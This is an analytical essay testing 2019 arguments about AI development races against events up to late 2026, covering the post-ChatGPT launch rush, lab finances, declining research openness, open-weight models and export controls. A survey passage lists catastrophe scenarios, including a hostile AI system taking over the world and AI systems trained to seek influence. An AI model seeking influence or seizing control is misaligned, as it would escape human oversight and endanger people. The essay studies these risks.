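Some AI safety researchers were also fairly optimistic. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah, then a doctoral student, gave a very rough 90 per cent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those most worried about the long-term future. He expected AI to improve gradually, giving developers time to notice and correct faults. He also expected developers to be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. His forecast could hold even with a good deal of racing, because companies could cut back on safety and cause serious harm without causing extinction.

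Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, drew on conversations with Shah and four other relative optimists. She thought much depended on whether developers would fix a faulty system or just "hack around" the problem and release it again. She proposed looking at cases where people in technology had corrected software even though it was against their short-term financial interest. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, Gleave, another of the five, said in advance what would make him think AI less likely to be safe, including more "arms race dynamics", for example between the United States and China.

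*Don't rely on a race to the top*, a later essay, grants that market pressure can make companies fix faults that neither they nor their customers want, but argues that this is different from getting every developer to adopt safe practices. Anthropic has a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It often cites this framework as an example that others copied, but Meta took another 17 months to publish one.

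### What specialists believed in 2020

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 of them (56 per cent) replied. The survey, which they published in 2021, asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause:

- A single hostile AI system rapidly becomes able to take over the world.
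- Several AI systems, trained by accident to seek influence, cause a catastrophe once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about.
- Developments in AI make a war between humans catastrophic.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median probability was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five scenarios, and 20 per cent for "other scenarios". But respondents disagreed widely. While 96 per cent of them gave at least one scenario a probability of 10 per cent or less, every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more. Respondents' median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Some 69 per cent had lowered their estimate for the first scenario since entering the field.

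None of the scenarios was a race, but racing could contribute to any of them, so the answers do not show how many specialists believed the arguments of 2019. They also do not show how likely the respondents thought a catastrophe was. Earlier surveys covered that question. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* recounts that Müller and Bostrom surveyed 550 people between 2012 and 2014. Those doing ordinary technical AI research put the chance of a catastrophe at around 7 per cent, while those in more speculative fields put it at around 20 per cent. People who already worry about AI may be more likely to answer such surveys. The 2020 sample came largely from organisations that work on the problem, so it records the opinions of people already concerned about AI, who did not agree on a forecast.

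### Rules for scoring

Events can test a conditional argument only when its conditions hold. If one lab had pulled far ahead after 2022 and been very careful, that would not have counted against the 2019 paper.

"Companies will compete" is also too easy a prediction, since nobody doubted it. An event supports the race argument only to the extent that it was more likely under that argument than under the sceptics' view. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an event had a 90 per cent chance under the race argument and an 85 per cent chance under the sceptics' view. If it happened, the odds in favour of the race argument would rise by a factor of only 1.06 (90 divided by 85). With chances of 60 and 20 per cent, the odds would triple if the event happened. They would halve if it did not, because the chances of it not happening were 40 and 80 per cent. Hardly anyone attached numbers to these claims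 at the time, so in practice the comparison is a matter of judgement.

Hindsight is the other difficulty. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that a careful selection of statistics about AI competition can support any story, because there are so many and there is so little agreement on which matter. The same is true of events. A rushed product launch makes the news, while a launch that a company quietly postpones for more testing may not. Anyone listing the claims in 2026 knows roughly what happened, and so can't entirely avoid this problem. It helps to state what would count as a miss for each claim, and to look for misses as hard as for hits.

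| Claim | Source | Hit | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close rivals speed up | Askell, Brundage and Hadfield | Labs bring releases forward in response to a rival | Labs keep to their own schedules, or hurry just as much when no rival is close |
| Safety falls below what each company would choose alone | Askell, Brundage and Hadfield | Labs drop tests or delays that they had called necessary, and rivals are the reason | Safety work holds up without outside rules that force it |
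| Research closes | Implied by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who listed secrecy as a way to protect a lead | Leading labs stop publishing methods in order to keep an advantage | They go on publishing, or stop mainly for other reasons, such as fear of misuse |
| States restrict technology | Brundage, Avin and colleagues, who thought export controls might work for chips | States limit sales of chips to rivals, and can enforce the limits | Trade stays open, or the limits prove unenforceable |
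| Governments take over projects | Assumed by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, whose model has states deciding when to deploy | A government runs or owns the leading project | Companies stay in charge, even if governments fund them or buy from them |
| Restraint by one actor changes little | Zwetsloot and Dafoe; Critch | One lab holds back and a rival soon releases something similar | Rivals follow its example, or nobody fills the gap |
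| Cooperation is possible under stated conditions | Askell, Brundage and Hadfield; Brundage, Avin and colleagues | Rivals cooperate where trust, checking and shared gains are high, and fail to where they are low | Cooperation has no relation to these conditions |

Some of these claims should count for more than others. The three about secrecy, export controls and government projects are partly readings of what the researchers implied or assumed, so a correct prediction on any of them should count for less than one the researchers argued for directly. Hardly anyone would have bet against the first claim, that close rivals speed up. The race argument and the sceptics differ most on the second, because Shah expected developers to take care and, according to the economic reply, they have a commercial reason to do so.

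It is also the hardest to check, since nobody can observe what a company would have done without rivals. The nearest substitute is what the company planned or promised before its rivals caught up. This is imperfect, because a company may abandon a plan for other reasons, such as learning that a test was useless or running short of money.

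## Did companies race after ChatGPT in the way described?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already had a chatbot that could compete with it, called LaMDA. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the company had spent years developing LaMDA but gave the public only limited access. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's management declared a "code red". Grant and Metz, drawing on an internal memo and a recording, reported that chief executive Sundar Pichai had upended the work of many groups. Staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments moved to building AI products in time for a conference in May. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) described how the company's whole agenda changed in nine days. Google's top lawyer then had to persuade the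 executives who reviewed new technology to drop their usual caution.

The companies had also been cautious for commercial reasons. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a republished Washington Post report, drew on interviews with six current and former Google and Meta employees, some of whom complained that fear of bad publicity kept new systems from becoming products. A chatbot that gives one direct answer also leaves less room for advertisements, which brought in more than 80 per cent of Google's revenue. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's ethics team until the company fired her, thought Google had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation, but might take the risk once ChatGPT threatened its core business. This fits the 2019 argument well, because Google became less willing to wait as waiting became a greater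 threat to its business.

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, initially for "trusted testers" (Fortune, 2023). The next day Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "a race starts today", according to Michigan Public (2023). A day later, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value after Bard made a factual error in an advertisement, Michigan Public reported. Economists who doubt that companies race to the bottom expect penalties like this to keep companies careful. Google still released Bard to the public in March.

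Almost at once, users found that Bing's chatbot failed basic questions about the current year and got financial calculations wrong, according to Fortune. Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, that after 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into replies that did not suit its intended tone. Microsoft had not fully foreseen that people would chat with it for entertainment. More testing might have revealed this, though some researchers shared OpenAI's view that developers can learn about real harms only by releasing a system to the public.

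Employees at both companies had objected in advance. One Google tester called Bard "a pathological liar", and another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Two Google employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop the launch, according to a New York Times article quoted in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*. The companies replied that they had limited the first releases and built filters against harmful content. The Times article also quotes an email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He wrote that the first company to launch would win in the long run just because it started earlier, sometimes by only weeks.

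So the first claim on the scorecard, that close rivals speed up, seems right. It is less clear how much earlier Google launched its chatbot because of the rivalry. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Pichai as saying that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line". Bard reached the public less than four months after ChatGPT, so on one reading of that remark the rivalry changed the date very little. A former Google engineer also said that the company had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022. But Pichai had a reason to play down any panic, since he had written in May 2023 that "building AI responsibly is the only race that really matters", as PYMNTS reported. The memo and recording from December 2022 seem better evidence, and they describe Google changing its plans because of a rival.

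### The race by December 2026

Three years later, in November 2025, Google released Gemini 3. About two weeks after that, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" of his own in a memo. According to Goldman, he moved resources to ChatGPT, delayed other projects and promised a new reasoning model the following week. Advertising is the only delayed project Goldman names, so the memo is evidence that OpenAI hurried, but not that it reduced safety work.

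Model releases have since become very frequent. NDTV cites a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei in which ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026. It gives 10 to 12 or more for the big American labs, but that figure includes updates and variants, so the two totals may not be comparable. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* notes that Anthropic released one model on 28 September and another on 7 October, although the heads of four leading labs had just agreed in public that progress should slow. These counts are weak evidence for the race argument, since any fast-growing software industry would release products often.

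Anthropic's finances are better evidence of pressure. By the time it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, it had nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year as $16.3 billion, nearly 14 times the figure a year earlier. The commitments equal about 28 years of revenue at the first-half rate. Anthropic can meet them only if sales keep growing very quickly or investors keep supplying money, and both are harder if a rival has a better model.

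Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in those six months may be a poor measure of its spending, though ABC News treated it as one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (2026) reported that most of the company's $42 billion loss in 2025 came from a change in the estimated value of its liabilities. Its operating loss that year was a little over $8 billion.

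Labs also compete for investors. Saini and Wang (2026), in *Anthropic moves toward IPO, stepping up race with OpenAI*, reported that Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in late May, passing OpenAI's. Some analysts told Saini and Wang that the two companies were racing to list before Wall Street ran out of capital. Anthropic's offering in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported a first-day gain that would have raised this to roughly $1.75 trillion.

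Altman chose to wait before listing OpenAI. He said listing during a major change in what models can do could push the company to put investors' expectations ahead of safety, according to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private While Anthropic Eyes IPO* (2026). But OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also have expectations. Waiting had a commercial benefit too. One analyst told Saini and Wang that OpenAI could now watch how investors reacted to Anthropic's accounts before pricing its own shares.

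In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes the opposite view, arguing that the money from the listing makes it easier to do the right thing. He promises that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure". He has a point, because a company with cash can survive a delay. But the $79.4 billion Anthropic expected to receive covers only about 9 per cent of its computing commitments.

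### Was there an advantage in being first?

The 2019 argument requires at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and ChatGPT seems to have had one among consumers. It gained more than a million users in five days. By late 2025 it had 800 million weekly users, while Gemini had 650 million monthly users. A weekly count leaves out people who use a product less often, so the gap was wider than those numbers suggest. OpenAI expected nearly $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT that year.

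Early users also helped improve the product. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told The Washington Post that OpenAI had gained a real advantage by releasing its models, because people had been rating the models' answers for two years. He said its technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer who left Google to found Character.AI, said engagement with his chatbots rose by more than 30 per cent the first time he used such feedback.

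Meta had released a similar chatbot, BlenderBot, three months before ChatGPT. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said people found it boring "because it was made safe". The advantage therefore went to the first chatbot people enjoyed. If LeCun was right about the reason, the harm to Meta from being cautious about content outweighed the benefit of releasing early.

Companies that entered the market later have also done well. Anthropic earned more in the first half of 2026 than OpenAI had expected to earn from ChatGPT in all of 2025, though the market grew quickly between those periods.

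Rivals have also copied the technology quickly. SemiAnalysis compared models on a combined score and found that open-weight models caught up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 16 months after its release. They matched GPT-4o after about seven months, in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimated that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on its index. Its previous estimate, from earlier data, was three months.

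The size of the gap depends on the test. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that a recent open-weight model was four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for models from 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on cyber skills and about seven on understanding photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private questions. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may be more accurate. The figure of "about four months" is best read as the low end of the range of estimates.

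Prices have also fallen, by up to 50 times in three years according to Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla also found that open models handle about a third of AI use but earn only 4 per cent of the revenue. If closed models account for the rest, they earn about twelve times as much for the same amount of use. Some of that difference comes from brand, convenience and open models being free to download, but it also suggests that customers pay a lot for the newest models while those models stay ahead.

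Leading seems to give a company a moderate advantage that it has to keep renewing, which can create more pressure than a secure lead would. Two extra months of testing would use up half of a four-month lead, but only about 6 per cent of a three-year one. Companies also respond to the advantage they expect, whether or not it exists. Schillace thought that weeks could decide the long-term winner, and although the evidence since then suggests he was probably wrong, his email would still have encouraged haste.

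### Did the race have an end?

The commercial race has looked perpetual. International Business Times observed that none of the leading labs has said what "winning" would mean. One company can lead in test scores while another has more customers or a cheaper product. In the week that OpenAI began rolling out a new ChatGPT interface, Google announced a workplace assistant and Anthropic's new small model cost about 75 per cent less to run than its predecessor, but none of these would end the race.

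Belief in recursive self-improvement complicates the answer. This is the idea that AI systems could help build better AI systems, which would then do the same, speeding up progress. Anthropic's published timeline places recursive self-improvement in early 2027, according to International Business Times. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware, in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that leading companies were already experimenting with it.

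If they are right, a short lead could suddenly become a long one. If progress became ten times faster, a company four months ahead would lead by as much progress as the industry used to make in 40 months. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* mentions in a footnote that very rapid progress could widen the gaps between companies until the leader can undermine its competitors. A company that expects this has a strong reason to be ahead when the acceleration begins, even if a four-month lead matters little in an ordinary year.

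The 2019 paper called the case for an endpoint speculative, and in 2026 nobody knew whether one existed, but companies had begun to plan for something close to one. Expecting such an endpoint could also make them more willing to cooperate, because they would all suffer if they lost control of the process. That may be one reason the labs that expected faster progress also called for a slower pace in September 2026.

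### Were rivals close, and did the lead change hands?

This condition is the easiest to confirm. In August, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63 points on an index of general ability, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 53, according to *China's AI boom triggers global tech realignment* (Fong, 2026). In mid-July, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models, all came from Chinese companies (Fortune, 2026). Developers there may care more about price than most customers do, so this ranking probably overstates China's share of the whole market.

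The lead has also passed from company to company. Most people in the field considered Google the leader in research before ChatGPT, and then OpenAI took over. Google recovered with Gemini 3, Anthropic was ahead for much of 2026, and OpenAI had regained some momentum in sales by October. Some of these leads were in test scores and others in revenue or valuation. ChatGPT kept its lead in users even while Altman was declaring his emergency. Still, no company was so far ahead that it could ignore the others. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, an anti-monopoly group, told Tom's Hardware that the leading labs "don't have huge moats".

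The 2019 paper suggested that perpetual races tend to produce one dominant leader. Four years after ChatGPT, no such leader had yet emerged, so the conditions for a damaging race had lasted longer than the paper implied.

### What did the early writers not foresee?

A consumer product, ChatGPT, triggered the race. Writers in 2019 mostly used self-driving cars, facial recognition, weapons and AGI as examples, and none of them predicted that a free chatbot would set the pace for the industry. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, told The Washington Post that people had expected China to push the United States, but it "looks like it's start-ups".

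The rivalry predated ChatGPT. In 2019, the year Askell, Brundage and Hadfield published their paper, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Nadella and Bill Gates that competitors' progress in AI had made him "very, very worried" (Confino, 2024). The exchange helped to start Microsoft's investment in AI. ChatGPT then made the competition visible to customers and shareholders, who could try the products and compare them.

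The sums involved were also far larger than any the early writers discussed. They counted testing, delays and lost sales among the costs of safety to a company, but they did not consider a company that had committed to buying hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing before it had the revenue to pay for it. A delay may threaten such a company's ability to raise money as well as its place in the market.

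Large investments have also tied rivals together. Google competes with Anthropic, but it also supplies Anthropic with computing power and bought shares in it before the listing, so it gains something when Anthropic succeeds. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take fewer risks when they mind less about losing to each other. Owning shares in a rival might have this effect, though Google's reaction to ChatGPT suggests that the company cares more about protecting its own business.

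The founders' behavior is the hardest part to reconcile with the 2019 argument. A New York Times history reprinted in the Barrington Hills Observer (2023) reports that the men who said they were most worried about AI were among the most determined to build it. They believed they alone had the morals and skill to make it safe. When they disagreed, they left to start new labs, and each split added a competitor and made the others hurry.

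Askell, Brundage and Hadfield had expected motives other than profit mostly to favour safety. In this case, concern for safety brought more companies into the race, even if it also made each of them more careful. The founders may also have had motives they didn't state. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) describes them as determined to share in AI's riches too, and ambitious people have a strong motive to believe that nobody else can be trusted to develop AI.

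## Did AI research become less open, as predicted?

In 2019, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield listed secrecy among the ways to protect a lead, implying that competition would make AI research less open. Others also expected labs to publish less, but for safety reasons. So if labs did become more secretive, that would support the race argument only to the extent that they did so to stay ahead.

### Why people expected labs to close

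In 2017, the leading companies still shared much of their AI research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that year, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. He was more concerned with whether openness was good for the world than with whether it would last, and he thought it would make a race closer. If all developers can use the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can build systems near the state of the art.

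Bostrom argued that a leader with close rivals has little room to delay for safety, as in the model he co-wrote with Armstrong and colleagues. He added that a large enough group of rivals would probably include at least one willing to go ahead without safeguards.

He made an exception for safety techniques, which he thought developers should share. He also considered a developer that starts open and stops sharing its work once AI becomes dangerous. It would get the early benefits of openness and avoid the later drawbacks, but nobody could rely on its openness as a promise to share the gains from advanced AI.

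OpenAI made a similar prediction in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. It said that it published most of its AI research, but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future and sharing safety research to become more important. It also worried in the Charter about a competitive race, but did not give competition as a reason to publish less.

The first test of the prediction was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, but held back the largest version because people might use it to produce misleading news or impersonate others. Critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention and complained that other researchers could not check its results. Supporters thought labs should practise being cautious before they had a truly dangerous model. That August, two computer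 science graduates released a replica they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the largest version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Commercial rivalry played little part in that argument. The motives were more mixed in 2020, when OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-3 and sold access to the model, which let it block harmful uses and charge for other uses. OpenAI still published GPT-3's size, its design and the mix of data it had trained on. By 2025, offering access without releasing the weights was the most common way to release a notable model, according to Stanford's AI Index, as summarised in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026).

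### What changed after ChatGPT

In March 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more as models became more powerful. OpenAI did publish a system card, a document describing a model's risks and how the developer has tested for and tried to reduce them.

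Google had already changed its policy in February 2023, when Jeff Dean, its longtime head of AI, told staff to hold off sharing their work with the outside world, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Until then, Dean had run his department like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* reported that one reason for the change was concern that Google's own papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT.

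Google DeepMind later tightened its publication rules as well. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) described a Financial Times investigation based on interviews with seven current and former scientists at the lab. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the lab had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the lab releasing the transformer papers now. These accounts are better evidence of the policy than of its effects, because they are testimony and nobody has published a count of the papers held back.

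Secrecy may have led some staff to leave DeepMind. Bostrom had pointed out that researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, which gives a lab that wants the best people a reason to be open. Researchers at Zeki, which tracks where AI specialists work, told Fortune (2026) that the tighter rules might have made DeepMind less attractive. But of the people who had left in the previous 12 months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Both companies are secretive about how they train their models, so people are unlikely to have moved there for the freedom to publish those methods.

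### Measuring openness

The most systematic evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. They score each company's disclosures about its main model on 100 points. In the 2025 edition, 34 points covered the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 covered the model itself, including tests of its risks, and 36 covered its use and effects. Two researchers score each point separately, and the company can challenge the result.

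| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Much of the 17-point fall in 2025 may come from changes in the test. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine of the 100 indicators the same, added 55 new ones and made some of the old ones stricter. Four companies entered the index for the first time, with an average score below 22. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. The rise in 2024 is also hard to interpret, because that was the first year the researchers asked companies to send in reports, and companies used them to disclose things they had never made public.

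Other signs of a decline do not depend on the average. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to send a report fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, as Stanford HAI reported, and OpenAI's fell by 14 points. Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost six points or fewer.

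IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, earned three or fewer. Because companies in the same industry behaved so differently, Wan and colleagues concluded that transparency depends mostly on how much a company values it. But IBM also had less to lose than OpenAI by explaining how its model worked. It estimated that the model had cost $10 million to build, and it was not competing to have the most capable one. Wan and colleagues also found that developers were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computing power. The race argument would predict that, because those models are the hardest to match and so the most valuable to protect.

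### Why would a company give its model away?

While the leading companies were becoming less open, others were releasing the weights of models that had been expensive to train. Meta began doing this with its Llama models in 2023. The Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have since released open-weight models that come much closer to the best closed ones. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2, Fortune reported.

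A company that is behind has less to hide and may earn money in other ways if people use its model. A simple theory in which competition leads to secrecy leaves this out, because it treats every company as if it had a lead to protect. Bostrom gave the example of a software firm that gives away its program to sell technical support. In AI, a company might sell cloud computing or chips, both of which become more useful when good models are free. A free model also limits what the leader can charge. Customers who would not send their data to a Chinese company may be willing to run its model on their own machines.

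As an invented example, suppose the leader earns $100 million a year by selling access to its model and a follower earns $10 million. If either company releases its weights, it loses those sales but gains $30 million in other business. The leader would be $70 million worse off and the follower $20 million better off. The same competition can therefore push one company to keep its weights private and another to release them.

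If this is right, followers should become more secretive as they catch up, and leaders should open only models that are not their best. OpenAI's behaviour fits the second prediction. Two days after releasing its open models in 2025, it launched the more capable GPT-5 without releasing its weights. Model rankings fit it too. On 1 September 2026, the top four models on one general index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

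Even these releases are only partly open. Mozilla examined 16 notable ones and found that none included all the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### The letters of July 2026

In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the government not to restrict open models too early. By early August it had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories included Meta, Amazon, Google and OpenAI.

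The signatories argued that open weights increase competition and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They admitted that nobody can take weights back after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that closed models can also be stolen or misused, and that open models let more people find flaws and help defenders keep up with attackers.

Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or software built on other companies' models, so they would profit from more free models. OpenAI and Google had less obvious reasons to sign, since their best models are closed. The day before the letter appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune (2026). But the two companies gave up little by supporting the letter, because it did not commit them to opening anything.

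According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign. Some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. In a reply published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubted that wide access would always help defenders more than attackers. In biology, for instance, a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. By September, the US government had decided against a ban, according to Mozilla.

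### Was competition the reason?

By 2026 the picture was mixed:

| What a lab could share | What happened |
|---|---|
| Training data | Mostly closed. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed nothing about its size or make-up |
| Computing power | Mostly closed. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much their final training run used |
| The model's size and design | Closed at OpenAI, Google, Amazon and xAI, but largely open at Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek |
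| New research methods | More closed than before 2023 at Google and OpenAI |
| Weights | Closed for the most capable models, but open for many that are slightly behind |
| Safety tests | Results mostly published, but usually without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests |

Competition explains better than safety why companies became more secretive about research methods when they did. Google changed its policy within three months of ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI published its much less informative report on GPT-4 a month later. Sutskever ranked competition above safety as a reason for the secrecy. DeepMind's six-month delay also makes more sense as a way to protect a lead. A dangerous method would usually still be dangerous six months later, although a delay can give defenders time to prepare.

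The details that labs withheld also suggest that they were more concerned about competition than misuse. A criminal probably couldn't misuse the amount of electricity a training run consumed or the number of words in its data, but a rival could learn from both. Labs kept publishing tests of dangerous capabilities, which might interest a criminal more than either figure.

Legal risk is a third explanation for secrecy about training data. Copyright holders have sued several AI companies, and Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. A company that names the books it copied may give evidence to people who want to sue it. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, blamed both competition and fear of liability. They found in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published the summaries of training data that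 European Union law requires. Of the five summaries they could find from other developers, four met the standard, so writing an adequate summary was evidently not too hard for a well-funded lab.

Safety is a more plausible reason for withholding weights. OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights before it had much of a business to protect, and releasing weights has become more dangerous as models have become better at hacking and biology. But withholding them also protects a company's sales, so the two motives are difficult to separate.

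The prediction that research would close therefore seems right about the leading labs' methods, and competition was probably the main reason. It was wrong about the industry as a whole, because followers had reasons to open their models. These open models also limited what the leaders gained from secrecy. The best of them stayed only months behind, although on Bostrom's reasoning closing should have widened the leaders' lead and given them more time for safety work. Rivals could learn from the followers' releases, from researchers who changed jobs, and through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Amodei wrote that distillation could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones, even with far fewer chips.

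### Did secrecy make safety claims harder to check?

Secrecy about data makes test results harder to trust. If a model's training data included a test's questions, the model may score well because it memorized the answers. Outsiders can't rule this out without knowing what was in the training data. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests. Nor did any company publish enough for outsiders to reproduce its safeguard tests.

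DeepMind may also have held back some findings about safety or reliability. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers told the Financial Times the lab had withheld work that made Google's models look weak, as well as work on flaws in OpenAI's models. Withholding the work on OpenAI's models is harder to explain commercially, since publishing it would seem to help Google, though it might also have led OpenAI to publish flaws in Google's models. Withholding either kind of work would have deprived customers and other researchers of information they could have used to judge the models.

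Open weights solve only part of this problem, because they let anyone test a model but don't reveal what its developer knew about the risks before releasing it. Whether a company releases its weights is also a poor guide to how much it tells the public about the dangers. On the part of the 2025 index that covers risks, OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 60 per cent, while Meta and DeepSeek scored 20 per cent and Alibaba scored zero. But IBM and AI21 Labs, which also share their weights, scored 100 and 60 per cent.

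Labs could keep secrets from competitors and still share them with inspectors. Bostrom had recommended partial openness, in which outsiders help with a project's safety work and oversee its plans without seeing everything else. Brundage and colleagues proposed outside audits in 2020 for similar reasons. A lab could show an auditor its training data or its use of computing power under a confidentiality agreement. Some companies do let outsiders test their models before release, but Wan and colleagues found that this was far from universal. Competition explains why labs keep information from rivals much better than it explains why a lab would refuse auditors access.

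## Did the arguments foresee chip export controls and the contest between the United States and China?

Before 2022, the researchers who worried most about AI races had doubts about export controls. Most of the enthusiasm came from national security analysts who wanted the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China. But people in both groups had noticed that China depended on foreign machines to make advanced chips.

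### What people recommended before 2022

Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019), in *Export Controls in the Age of AI*, called export controls a niche tool because algorithms can cross borders through any internet connection and the United States had a monopoly on few parts of AI. They also feared that export controls could harm American industry, citing satellite components, where the US share of the world market fell from 90 per cent in 1995 to 56 per cent in 1999. But the law they partly blamed for this fall came at the end of that period, so it can't explain much of it.

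Dafoe had co-written the article on structural risk six months earlier, and the same worry appears in this one. He and his co-authors thought a "techno-military race" could be terribly destructive, partly because hostile economic blocs would find it harder to work together on other global problems. The one exception to their doubts was the equipment and expertise needed to make AI chips, in which a few democracies still led and which they could plausibly control.

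Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, explained why that exception was awkward. In their theory, a technology is strategic if it meets three conditions: it is important, companies and armed forces would neglect some of its benefits or risks without government help, and those benefits or risks fall on one country instead of spreading to its rivals. They multiplied these factors, so a technology that scores zero on one of them isn't strategic, however important it is.

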